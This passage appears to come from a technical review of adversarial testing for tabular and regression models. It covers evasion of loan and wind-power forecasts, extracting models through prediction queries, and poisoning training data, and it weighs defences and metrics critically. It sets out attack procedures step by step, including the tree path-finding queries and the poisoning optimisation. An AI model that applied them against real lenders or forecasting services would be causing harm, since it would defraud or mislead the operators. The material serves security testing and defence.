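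1. Compute the Jacobian at the row and scale its columns by how much each input usually varies.
2. Solve the linear problem exactly. For an L2 budget, the answer is the direction that the scaled Jacobian stretches most. For L-infinity, every input moves by the full budget in the direction of its slope's sign. For L1, which limits the sum of all changes, the whole budget goes to one input.
3. The opposite change solves the linear problem equally well, so run the network on both and keep the one that lands further from the true value.

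Extra gradient steps afterwards helped only marginally. The table shows results for an L2 budget of 0.1. "Error" is the average distance from the true value, and "change" is the average distance from the clean prediction.

| Predicted quantity | Error, clean | Error, Gaussian noise | Error, attack | Change, noise | Change, attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power plant output | 0.0064 | 0.0065 | 0.0103 | 0.0013 | 0.0040 |
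| Wine quality | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Abalone age | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.40 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Flight arrival time | 0.0092 | 0.0096 | 0.0209 | 0.0026 | 0.0118 |

The attack moved predictions 3 to 14 times as far as noise of the same size. Noise also moved them in both directions, so it hardly affected the average error and even lowered it slightly for wine. Under the attack, the rise in error is almost the same as the change in the prediction, because step 3 picks the harmful direction. That step uses the true value, which a real attacker may not know. (The power plant and flight errors are apparently on a rescaled output, so the rows can't be compared with each other.)

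Gupta and colleagues also report a percentage error that makes noise look far more harmful than it is. On the wine data, it is 0.34 for noise and 0.41 for the attack. The formula averages only over rows where the error rose, leaving out rows where noise reduced it.

The attack accepts a mutability mask, which is better applied before solving than after. Suppose the first input of the linear example is fixed. Setting the first component of the L2 attack to zero leaves a shift of about 0.117. Solving with only the other two inputs gives 0.206, because the whole budget then goes to them. Under L-infinity the order makes no difference here, since the inputs don't share a budget.

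When Gupta and colleagues masked the categorical columns of the flight data, the average change stayed at 0.012. They conclude that categorical data have little effect, which seems too strong. An L2 budget of 0.1 is much too small to replace one airline or time slot with another, so the test shows only that small changes producing invalid category values have little effect. In the wine test, masking three of the 11 columns increased the average change from 0.12 to 0.13. An attack on all 11 columns could have made the same changes, so the closed-form solution evidently isn't always the true worst case.

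None of this helps with tree ensembles, whose slopes are zero almost everywhere. For those, the exact output bounds do the same job.

### Steering a wind-power forecast

Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, tested whether an attacker can choose what a model predicts. They attacked two kinds of neural network that forecast wind power for the next eight hours. The first was an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step. They trained one for each of ten Australian wind farms to predict the farm's output from its past output and wind speed forecasts. The second was a CNN, a type of network designed for images, which predicted output for the whole of Germany from weather maps with 100 × 85 wind speeds each.

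The attacker could change only the wind speeds, by at most 0.15 in scaled units, or about 0.5 metres per second. Heinrich and colleagues chose this limit from the power curve of a common turbine, on which such a change should never alter the real output by more than 10% of rated power. This limit is much better justified than most because it also gives a standard for judging the forecast. If the forecast moves by far more than 10%, the change in wind speed doesn't fully account for it.

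An untargeted attack, which simply maximises the error, gave these RMSEs as a percentage of installed capacity:

| Model | Training | No attack | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, single farms | Ordinary | 12.90 | 15.30 |
| LSTM, single farms | Adversarial | 13.24 | 14.99 |
| CNN, Germany | Ordinary | 5.24 | 46.18 |
| CNN, Germany | Adversarial | 6.22 | 7.77 |

The more accurate model was by far the more vulnerable. Random noise hardly changed either model's average error, even with the worst of 100 draws for each forecast, so a noise test would have missed this vulnerability.

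In the targeted attacks, the attacker tried to make the forecast follow a given eight-hour curve, which was rising, falling, constant or a zigzag. In the semi-targeted attacks, the attacker tried to do as much damage as possible while keeping the forecast within a band, such as 50% to 75% of capacity. The band lets the attacker avoid absurd forecasts that an operator would notice. The attack enforces it by subtracting a large penalty when the forecast leaves the band.

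Success now has two sides, and the study scores them separately. Let $E$ and $E'$ be the RMSE against the actual output before and after the attack, and $D$ and $D'$ the distance from the attacker's target before and after. Then

$$\text{performance} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1-E'/E}\right) \qquad \text{deformation} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1-D/D'}\right)$$

A score of 1 means the attack achieved nothing. If the error doubles, or the distance to the target halves, the corresponding score falls to 0.37. The Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS) is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either score is low. A tester can weight one score more heavily. If the target is a band, $D$ is the distance to the band's nearest edge, and is zero inside the band.

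| Attacker's goal | LSTM | CNN | CNN, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Falling | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Constant | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Zigzag | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 0–25% of capacity | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 25–50% | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 50–75% | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 75–100% | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

The component scores are often more informative than the total. After adversarial training, the CNN had a deformation score of 0.90 for the rising curve but a performance score of only 0.65. This means the attacker mostly failed to force the forecast into that shape but still made it less accurate.

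Dividing by the clean error creates the same difficulty as Nguyen and Raff's percentages. Suppose the actual output is 40% of capacity and the attacker wants a forecast of 80%. One model predicts 45% and the attack moves it to 50%. Its error doubles and its TARS is 0.51. A more accurate model predicts 41% and the attack moves it to 46%. The shift is the same and the attacked forecast is closer to the truth, but the error grows sixfold and the TARS is 0.01. This may explain some of the gap between the LSTM and the CNN, but it can't explain most of it, since the CNN's error under attack was also three times the LSTM's in absolute terms.

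For bands, the deformation score is 1 if the clean forecast already lies inside the band and stays there, even though this is the outcome the attacker wanted. Wind output is often low, which is probably why the ordinary CNN scored 0.59 on deformation for the lowest band and at most 0.18 for the others.

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the CNN is vulnerable because it has many inputs. Each hour's forecast uses five hours of maps, or 42,500 wind speeds, whereas the LSTM receives one wind speed per hour. Their explanation fits the linear formula, in which an L-infinity attack adds up the effect of every input. But the two models also differ in design, data and region, so the study doesn't isolate the cause.

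In one example, the LSTM's forecast came close to the attacker's target curve only at a budget of 3.0, or about 10 metres per second. At that budget, the altered wind speeds themselves had roughly the same shape as the curve. The forecast was reasonable for the false wind speeds the model received, so the remedy is to protect the weather data.

### Forecasts made from a stream of readings

Most of the recent attacks on numerical outputs target forecasts. For tabular regression, Dyrmishi and colleagues found in 2025 that classification attacks can in theory be adapted by changing the objective, but that the supporting theory and evaluation methods are missing. They suggest that regression datasets are scarce and that attackers have less reason to target such models. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), which studies energy forecasts, reports that attacks on forecasting models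 are also less explored than attacks on time-series classifiers.

A forecasting model reads a sliding window of recent values. If the window holds 24 hourly meter readings, the 9 o'clock reading appears in 24 successive inputs. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) observe in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* that earlier attacks altered each window separately, so they could raise the 9 o'clock reading in one window and lower it in the next. Somebody who tampers with a meter can give that reading only one value. This constraint is the forecasting counterpart of the debt rule, and an attack that ignores it probably overstates what tampering can do.

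One attack combines the gradients for each reading across all the windows that contain it, then applies a single change to that reading. On three datasets and four models, it reportedly did more damage than earlier attacks under the same restriction. It still seems to assume information that a live attacker wouldn't have, because some of the windows that contain a 9 o'clock reading also contain readings from later in the day.

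Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, simulate an attacker who alters only some time steps as the data arrive. The target model forecasts household electricity use one step ahead and gives a range for each prediction. The attack starts whenever that range is among the widest recent ones, with a set cutoff such as the widest 10%. They report that it raised the RMSE by a factor of up to 2.42 while attacking fewer than 10% of time steps.

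The factor of 2.42 uses the RMSE on the attacked steps alone. If a tenth of the steps had 2.42 times their usual error and the rest were unaffected, the RMSE over the whole period would rise by only about 22%, assuming that all steps were equally hard to predict, which they probably weren't. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe a wide range as a sign of confidence, but it normally means the opposite, and they themselves remark that ranges widen in volatile periods. The attack therefore seems to pick the moments when the model is least certain and its errors are already large. The paper also uses "baseline" both for the clean model and for an attack on every time step, and a factor of 2.42 would mean something quite different in each case.

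### Sorting outputs into bands

A tester can run classifier attacks on the loss model by splitting its predicted losses at a single cutoff of €1,600, but this misses large changes that don't cross the cutoff. The tester can instead use more bands, such as €0–500 and €500–1,000, and treat each band as a class. However, a small change that crosses a band's edge still counts as a success, and a large change within a band still counts as a failure.

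The success rate therefore depends heavily on the width of the bands. Suppose predictions are spread evenly and an attack can move any of them by up to €50 in either direction. The share that can change band is then €100 divided by the width of the band:

| Width of band | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| €1,000 | 10% |
| €500 | 20% |
| €200 | 50% |
| €100 | 100% |

The model and the attack are the same in all of these rows. Bands that each hold the same number of applicants don't solve the problem, because they are narrow where predictions are crowded and very wide at the top. If the highest band is "€3,000 or more", an attack can cut a predicted loss from €9,000 to €3,100 without changing the band.

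Ordinary errors also add to the success rate. He and colleagues define success as an output that differs from the true label, which is reasonable for a good classifier. But if the loss model has an RMSE of €400 and the bands are €500 wide, more than half of its predictions will be in the wrong band before any attack, assuming normally distributed errors. The tester would have to count only predictions that started in the right band, or compare each prediction under attack with the clean one.

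If a wrapper returns only the band, its output is flat with jumps at the edges, so attacks that estimate slopes fail, as they do on trees. HopSkipJump still works, but it searches for the smallest input change that crosses an edge and stops just beyond it. The recorded movement of the output therefore mainly reflects how far the original prediction was from the edge, and gives little indication of how far an attacker could have pushed it.

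Banding is appropriate when the lender acts on bands, for instance by charging a higher interest rate above an expected loss of €1,600. Crossing that edge costs the lender money even if the prediction moves by only €2. The wrapper can still save the underlying number next to the band, so that the tester also sees the €5,900 fall that did not cross an edge.

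## Extraction tests on classifiers and regression models

An extraction test doesn't require the tester to specify a tolerance or a direction of harm, because the attacker only wants a surrogate that gives the same outputs as the target. The number of queries needed depends heavily on what the target reveals. A competitor can copy the linear loss model by submitting nine applications, but needs many more to copy the model that returns only a label.

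### Solving for the weights

A linear model with $d$ inputs has $d$ weights and an intercept, so $d+1$ exact answers determine it. With two inputs, the model is $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, and three queries are enough:

| Query | Answer | What it reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 5 | $b = 5$ |
| (1, 0) | 7 | $w_1 = 7 - 5 = 2$ |
| (0, 1) | 4 | $w_2 = 4 - 5 = -1$ |

The attacker can now predict the answer for any other row, such as 6 − 2 + 5 = 9 for (3, 2). This works only if the three queries don't lie on one line. If the third query had been (2, 0), its answer of 9 would have followed from the first two, and $w_2$ would still be unknown. One extra query is a useful check, because a wrong prediction shows that the model isn't linear.

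Logistic regression, a common classifier, puts the same linear sum through a curve that turns it into a probability $p$. Converting the probability to log-odds reverses that step:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

The loan applicant's default probability of 0.22 becomes −1.27, and the attacker again has one linear equation per query.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used these equations to copy logistic regression models trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities matched the targets' almost exactly. The number of queries depends on the number of input features, not on the amount of training data, so a model trained on ten million loans takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a thousand.

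Queries to a neural network also give equations for its parameters, but these are nonlinear, and the solver can converge to a wrong solution. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 2,225 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 98.7% of test rows, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%.

Tramèr and colleagues also ran the first extraction attacks on commercial prediction services. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then attacked them as outsiders. Copying an Amazon model for the Adult income data took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. Many of those queries were used to work out the preprocessing, because Amazon sorted each numerical column into bins before passing it to the model. The attackers found the bin edges by varying one column at a time until the output changed. Copying a 64-column model for handwritten digits, with binning switched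 off, took 650 queries. Both copies matched the original models on every tested input.

### When the answer is only a label

An attacker who sees only labels can still obtain equations by finding where the label switches. Suppose the lender's label model is linear underneath. The competitor invents eight applicants who differ in columns other than income and uses about ten queries on each to find the income at which "refuse" becomes "approve". Each of these incomes gives one equation, and the eight equations together approximately determine the boundary. The attack takes about 80 queries, plus a few to find a suitable range of incomes for each applicant.

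Even an exact boundary doesn't reveal the probabilities. The sums $2x_1 - x_2 + 5$ and $20x_1 - 10x_2 + 50$ are positive for the same rows, so they produce the same labels, but the second gives much more extreme probabilities.

Lowd and Meek published a boundary search for linear classifiers in 2005. Tramèr and colleagues compared it with adaptive retraining, which works in rounds. In each round the attacker trains a surrogate on the answers so far, then queries the rows about which the surrogate is least certain. The table shows the average number of queries for their models:

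| Target | With probabilities | With labels only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 for over 99% agreement; 2,050 for the boundary search |
| Logistic regression, more classes | 260 | 26,000 for over 99.9% agreement |
| Small neural network | 5,410 for over 99.9% agreement | 108,200 for 99.2% agreement |

When the models returned only labels, these attacks needed about 20 to 100 times as many queries. For the neural networks, queries chosen near the decision boundary worked little better than random ones.

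### Finding the paths of a tree

A decision tree has no weights to solve for, but each leaf returns a fixed output, which an attacker can use to recognise the leaf. The path-finding attack by Tramèr and colleagues works as follows:

1. Send a random row and record the output.
2. For each numerical column, query its lowest and highest possible values while leaving the rest of the row unchanged. If the outputs differ, keep halving the range to find the split points.
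3. For each categorical column, try every category.
4. Write down the conditions for staying in the current leaf, and put one row for each newly found leaf in a queue.
5. Repeat with the next row in the queue until none are left.

BigML also accepted rows with missing values. When a tree reached a split on a missing column, the service returned the output stored at that split. An attacker could therefore start with an empty row, find the first split, and work down the tree. The next table compares the two versions on public BigML trees. Agreement is the share of test rows on which the copy and the target gave the same output.

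| Tree | Leaves | Distinct outputs | Complete rows: queries, agreement | Missing values: queries, agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722, 100% | 1,150, 100% |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652, 92.5% | 4,013, 100% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324, 87.2% | 21,808, 99.7% |
| Medical cover (regression) | 49 | 49 | 5,966, 100% | 1,788, 100% |
| Bitcoin price (regression) | 155 | 155 | 31,956, 100% | 7,390, 100% |

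Both versions of the attack copied the two regression trees perfectly. The attack can miss a split when leaves share an output, because it treats a range as having no split if both ends give the same output. Leaves of a classification tree often share a label and confidence score, whereas leaves of a regression tree rarely predict exactly the same number. A single tree that predicts losses would therefore be easier to copy than one of the same size that predicts labels.

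An attacker who queries a tree ensemble sees only the average or sum of its trees. According to *TrEEStealer* (2026), this is why query-based attacks can't recover the individual trees and why many people regard ensembles as a defence. But a competitor needs only the combined output. If every tree in a boosted loss model has a single split, the output is a sum of one separate effect per column, and a search along each column can recover these effects. With deeper trees, the effect of one column depends on the others and the number of combinations grows quickly, so an attacker would normally train a surrogate instead.

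### How good is the copy?

Accuracy is the share of the surrogate's answers that are correct, while fidelity is the share that match the target's. Suppose the target is wrong about 10 of 100 applicants. A surrogate that gets all 100 right has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 90%. One that gives the same answer as the target every time has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 100%. A competitor who wants to lend money would prefer the more accurate surrogate, while an applicant planning an evasion attack would prefer the one that matches the target. *BarkBeetle* (2025) lists accuracy and fidelity as separate goals, along with functional equivalence, which means behaving identically or nearly so on every possible input.

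None of these figures means much without a baseline. If the label model approves 790 of 1,000 applicants, a surrogate that always returns "approve" has a fidelity of 79% and has learned nothing about the model. Per-class fidelity, which measures agreement separately for each of the target's answers, exposes this:

| Surrogate | Fidelity | On approvals | On refusals | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
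| Always "approve" | 79% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| A | 90% | 97.5% | 61.9% | 79.7% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Surrogates A and B have the same fidelity, but A misses more than a third of the refusals. Per-class figures also need a baseline, since the constant surrogate scores 100% on approvals. The baseline for the average of the two per-class figures is 50%.

The baseline for accuracy is the share of rows with the most common true outcome. A stricter baseline, for both accuracy and agreement with the target, is a model that the attacker trains on their own labelled data without querying the target. If that model and the target are each 90% accurate, they agree on at least 80% of rows, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. An extraction attack's contribution is only its improvement over that model's scores.

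For regression, exact agreement is too strict, so the tester measures the typical distance between the two outputs and divides it by their spread:

$$\text{normalised RMSE} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\hat f(x_i) - f(x_i)\right)^2}}{\text{standard deviation of the } f(x_i)}$$

Here $f$ is the target and $\hat f$ the surrogate. A constant surrogate that always returns the target's average prediction has a normalised RMSE of 1. If predicted losses have a standard deviation of €800 and the surrogate's RMSE is €200, the normalised RMSE is 0.25. Some testers divide the RMSE by the range instead of the standard deviation. With losses from €0 to €9,000, that gives 2.2%, which is less impressive than it looks because the constant surrogate scores 8.9%. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) reports fidelity as $R^2$, which equals 1 minus the square of the normalised RMSE, so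 the constant surrogate scores 0.

Measured fidelity also depends on the choice of test rows. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks that use model explanations, point out that a copy with high fidelity on ordinary data can still miss branches of a tree that few real rows reach. They recommend testing claims of full model recovery on rows drawn uniformly from all possible values. But uniform rows can hide errors on real data. The copy of the email spam tree that agreed with its target on only 87.2% of real test rows agreed on 100% of uniform ones.

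### Surrogates from random, real and chosen queries

If the equations are unknown or too hard to solve, the attacker collects the target's predictions and trains an ordinary model on them. For a regression target, the attacker minimises squared error instead of classification error.

Random rows are the simplest queries, but they may miss many combinations of column values. *TabKD* (Pereira, Khadka and Lei, 2026) trains a generator to spread its queries evenly over pairs of columns. It first divides each column into bins within which the target's predictions are similar. It then rewards the generator for covering all combinations of bins for each pair of columns, and for producing rows on which the surrogate and target disagree. The paper's credit-default data has 23 columns, so five bins per column would give 253 pairs and 6,325 combinations, but each row covers 253 of them. Without using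 any real rows, TabKD achieved the highest agreement between surrogate and target in 14 of 16 tests against five other methods. The targets included XGBoost models and random forests, so ensembles don't prevent this kind of copying.

An attacker who queries a model with real records learns how it behaves on typical people. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) queried neural networks with a fifth of the records in three US census datasets. One of their two attacks achieved fidelity above 91% on all three.

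They then made 5,000 variants of each surrogate by randomly switching off a small share of its units. On the income data, with at most 3% switched off, between 20% and 74% of people received a different prediction from at least one variant. Adding variants can only raise that share, so the most different single variant is a better guide to what an attacker with one copy would face. It disagreed with the original surrogate on 8% to 10% of people.

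Attackers can actively choose queries, aiming for the rows that will improve the surrogate most. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats extraction as a case of active learning, in which a learner selects the examples to be labelled. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack of the same name that starts with one real row per class. The attack mixes and alters these rows to reach new regions, searches between rows with different labels for the boundary, and then changes one column at a time to values just above or below the quartiles of the attacker's own data.

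The next table gives fidelity after at most 1,000 queries. Autolycus is an earlier attack that uses the service's explanations of its predictions. The constant baseline is an estimate from the share of the largest class in each dataset and does not come from the study.

| Data | Target | Constant answer | Random column changes | Autolycus | CUTPURSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crop (17 classes) | Logistic regression | about 6% | 38.9% | 80.4% | 91.6% |
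| Crop | Decision tree | about 6% | 40.0% | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| Handwritten digits (10 classes) | Decision tree | about 10% | 30.7% | 42.7% | 49.6% |
| Adult income (2 classes) | Random forest | about 76% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Adult income | Decision tree | about 76% | 64.4% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| Nursery applications (3 classes) | Nearest neighbours | about 33% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 71.0% |

The 49.6% on handwritten digits is a better result than the 71.2% on Adult, where always answering "under $50,000" would probably have matched the tree more often than the surrogate did. The attacks aim for similar numbers of rows from each class, so the surrogate may predict the rarer class too often. If so, it could still have higher average per-class fidelity than that constant answer. CUTPURSE did worse than Autolycus on the nursery data because all the columns are categorical, and quartiles of arbitrary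 category codes are meaningless.

These three studies tested only classifiers. There is less evidence on regression. It includes the two BigML trees and a 2019 equation-solving attack on support vector regression, which *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) cites.

### Restricting what the model reveals

Rounding a model's outputs gives an attacker approximate equations instead of exact ones. Suppose the predicted loss falls by €30 for every €1,000 of income and the lender rounds to the nearest €50. Two queries with incomes €1,000 apart may then return the same loss. But if the incomes are €40,000 apart, the true difference is €1,200 and rounding can change it by at most €50, so the attacker's estimate lies between €28.75 and €31.25 per €1,000. Rounding therefore works best when the service also rejects unusual inputs, which limits how far apart the queries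 can be.

Rounded probabilities are least informative near 0 and 1. A reported 0.01 could correspond to log-odds from −5.29 to −4.18, while 0.50 corresponds to −0.02 to 0.02, so the attacker should choose rows with middling probabilities. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on equation solving. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than attacks that used only labels.

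Rounding confidence scores to three or four decimal places made the path-finding attack much less effective on most of the classification trees, because more leaves became indistinguishable. It had no effect on the regression trees, where the attack could already distinguish leaves by their predicted values. Rounding those values might hinder the attack, but it would also make the predictions less useful.

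The loss model has no class label to return instead of an exact amount, but the lender could return a band such as €500–1,000. This gives a linear model limited protection, because an applicant whose answer switches at the €1,000 edge has a predicted loss of €1,000, which is again an exact amount. Nine suitable switching points spread over two known edges determine all the weights, including their scale, and finding them takes perhaps 100 queries.

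A query limit does little against equation solving, which may need only nine ordinary-looking applications. It does more against path-finding, which sends thousands of queries that differ in one column, and against copying neural networks from labels. Surrogate training falls in between. With only 100 queries, CUTPURSE sometimes did worse than Autolycus, but in the examples that Magara and colleagues report, it had caught up by 250 queries. An attacker with several accounts can get around a per-customer limit.

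Explanations can undo all three restrictions. If the lender tells a refused applicant the smallest change that would get her approved, that one answer reveals a boundary point that would otherwise take about ten queries to find. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Khouna and colleagues that uses such answers to recover decision trees and even random forests exactly. The attack requires each answer to be the nearest possible change within a region the attacker chooses, which few real services would offer.

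Withholding explanations doesn't always help, however. Autolycus relies on column values that LIME, a common explanation method, includes in its output. When Magara and colleagues withheld those values, Autolycus's fidelity on the crop logistic regression fell from 80.4% to 39.5%. CUTPURSE reached 91.6% without any explanations because the values are quartiles of the data, and on that model it could estimate them from one row per class.

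Adding random noise has a similar weakness. If the lender adds fresh noise to every answer, an attacker can repeat a query 100 times and average the results, which cuts the noise to a tenth. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) presents an attack on regression models protected by differential privacy, a method that adds calibrated noise to hide individual records. Tramèr and colleagues explain that protecting training records this way doesn't necessarily prevent extraction, since a model whose weights are all zero regardless of its training data reveals nothing about any record but is still easy to copy.

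## Poisoning and backdoor tests

A poisoning test requires training a new model, unlike evasion and extraction tests, which leave the lender's model unchanged. The tester adds or alters training rows, trains a model on the result, and compares it with a model trained on the clean rows. This requires more than access to a prediction endpoint, which is why Dreadnode's platform leaves poisoning out. One training run is rarely enough, because finding out how much damage 100 bad rows can do means trying many different sets of 100 and retraining for each.

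Tabular foundation models can be poisoned without retraining because they take labelled examples as input with each query. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes attacks that corrupt these examples and so affect the next prediction. The tester still needs a way to change the examples.

### Choosing the worst rows

The attacker's task is an optimisation with another optimisation inside it:

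$$\max_{D_p}\ W(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta\ L(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\ \theta)$$

The inner part is ordinary training, which finds the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the loss $L$ on the clean rows $D_{\text{tr}}$ and the poisoned rows $D_p$ together. The outer part chooses the poisoned rows to maximise the trained model's error $W$ on a separate set of clean rows.

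A small regression shows both parts. The points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) lie on a line with slope 1. Suppose an attacker can add one row with an output of −3 and has to choose its input. The table shows the line that least squares fits to all four points, with the mean squared error on the three clean ones:

| Added row | Leverage | New slope | Error on clean rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, −3) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
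| (1, −3) | 0.45 | −0.09 | 1.32 |
| (2, −3) | 0.70 | −0.50 | 1.75 |
| (3, −3) | 0.83 | −0.54 | 1.70 |

Leverage measures how strongly a row pulls the line towards itself. With one input, the leverage of row $i$ among $n$ rows is

$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2}$$

so it grows with the distance from the average input. The clean line passes through 3 at $x = 3$, and the added row (3, −3) lies 6 below that. Its leverage is 0.83, so the new line drops by 83% of that distance, to −1.97. The row (0, −3) sits in the middle of the data, where it lowers the whole line by 0.75 but can't tilt it.

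Here, the row (2, −3) causes a slightly larger error than the row with the highest leverage. An attacker has to fit the line for each candidate to find this out.

With many rows and columns, trying every combination is hopeless, so attacks follow a gradient. When training finishes, the slope of the training loss with respect to the weights is zero. If a poisoned row $x_c$ moves a little, the weights have to move in a way that keeps the slope at zero, which gives

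$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial x_c} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta\,\partial x_c}$$

The attacker combines the effect of the poisoned row on the trained weights with the effect of the weights on the error, then changes the row's values in the direction that increases the error. For a linear model, an exact formula gives this direction. For a neural network, attackers usually approximate it by running only part of the training.

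### How much damage linear models suffered

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues carried out what they call the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. Their models predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on Lending Club loans, and house prices. They used 1,400 records from each dataset, a third of them for training, and poisoned between 4% and 20% of the training set. All inputs and outputs ranged from 0 to 1, and poisoned rows had to stay within that range.

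One poisoning attack on regression models copies random training rows, flips each output towards the opposite end of the range, and then uses gradient steps to make the rows more damaging. Earlier attacks on classifiers kept each poisoned row's label fixed during this search. With regression, the attack can adjust the numerical output along with the inputs, which made a large difference. On house prices with 20% poisoning, an adapted classifier attack gave LASSO, a linear regression that penalises large weights, a mean squared error of 0.054, while the best attack raised it to 0.369.

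A model that predicted 0.5 for every house would have an error of at most 0.25, so the lender would discard a model with an error of 0.369 after one check on clean data. The largest increase in mean squared error in the study was a factor of 155.7, or about 12.5 in RMSE. The loan data was harder to poison. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that this is because the relation there isn't linear, so the model's error was already high before the attack.

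In the warfarin test, 20% poisoning changed the LASSO model's recommended dose by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. With 8% poisoning, the median change was 75%.

The attacker may not need the victim's training data. When Jagielski and colleagues prepared the poisoned rows on a substitute dataset, the error was between 0.89 and 1.30 times that of the original attack in ten of twelve comparisons. They also tested an attack that takes a fraction of a second, compared with five to seven minutes for the gradient attack on house prices. It draws rows from a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as the training data, pushes the inputs to the ends of their ranges, and sets the output to whichever end of its range is further from the model's prediction. This attack was usually weaker than the gradient attack, but on the loan data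 it beat the gradient attack against LASSO by 11%.

### TRIM

The same study introduced a defence called TRIM, which assumes that poisoned rows fit the true relation badly:

1. Pick a random subset of rows, as large as the number of clean rows.
2. Fit the model to this subset.
3. Compute the error of every row, and keep the same number of rows with the smallest errors.
4. Refit, and repeat until the result stops changing.

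TRIM kept the error of the ridge and LASSO models to at most 1% above that of the clean models in every test. Huber regression, a standard method for data with outliers, made one poisoned ridge model 3.28 times worse than it was without a defence.

TRIM can still fail on the four-point example. The row (3, −3) pulls the line so close to itself that its error is only 1.03, while the genuine row (1, 1) has an error of 1.89. If TRIM starts from the three clean rows, it recovers the slope of 1. If it starts from any of the other three possible subsets, it keeps the poisoned row, discards a genuine one, and ends with a slope of −0.62 or −1.14. Running it from several starts and keeping the fit with the lowest error would solve the problem here. The published guarantee for TRIM applies to the best possible subset, which the algorithm doesn't always find.

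TRIM also needs an estimate of how many rows are poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) tested estimates from 0% to 10% and found that errors in either direction do harm. If the estimate is too low, poisoned rows remain. If it is too high, TRIM discards genuine rows, which may contain information the model needs. A test that gives TRIM the true number therefore measures its best-case performance.

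### Rows that look ordinary

Attackers can also make their rows resemble normal variation. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, let the attacker maximise

$$\alpha \cdot \text{damage} - (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{risk of detection}$$

The risk is the product of two errors, measured from lines one standard deviation above and below the clean regression line. It is lowest when the poisoned rows lie on one of these lines, where many genuine rows also lie. The attacker cares only about damage when $\alpha = 1$, and mostly about staying hidden when $\alpha = 0.1$.

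The tests covered four datasets, including Lending Club loans, and used linear models and neural networks. Stealthier poisoned rows did less damage to an undefended model, but the defences were less effective against them. At $\alpha = 0.1$, most defences increased the linear model's error, presumably partly because such a weak attack leaves little damage to undo, while the defences still delete genuine rows. Some defences also failed against the undisguised attack once more than about 15% of the data was poisoned.

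Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' own defence, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a prediction and a range of plausible outputs for each row, and removes rows whose outputs fall outside that range. Poisoned rows increase the scatter, so the range widens as their share grows, and the defender doesn't have to guess that share. BayesClean did better than most of the alternatives when more than 20% to 30% of the rows were poisoned. That is a large share for a lender's data, although they argue that it is realistic for networks of identical sensors. They designed the attack without any particular defence in mind, so BayesClean has not yet been tested against an attacker who knows how it works.

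### Flipped labels

The simplest way to poison a classifier is to change labels. Suppose the probability model bases the applicant's 22% default risk on 200 closed loans with similar profiles, 44 of which defaulted. If the broker marks five of those defaults as repaid, the rate falls to 19.5% and she gets her loan. In a training set of 10,000 loans, this poisons only 0.05% of the rows, and the model's overall accuracy would hardly change. With the loss model, changing a single row can have a similar effect, because recording one €9,000 loss as zero lowers the average for the 200 loans by €45.

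Studies that flip labels throughout the data differ on which models are most robust. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits reduced logistic regression's accuracy by 7 percentage points and a random forest's by less than one. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), the random forest's accuracy fell almost in proportion to the share of flipped labels, while a support vector machine and a neural network lost less accuracy. A lender can't assume from either result that its own tree ensemble is safe.

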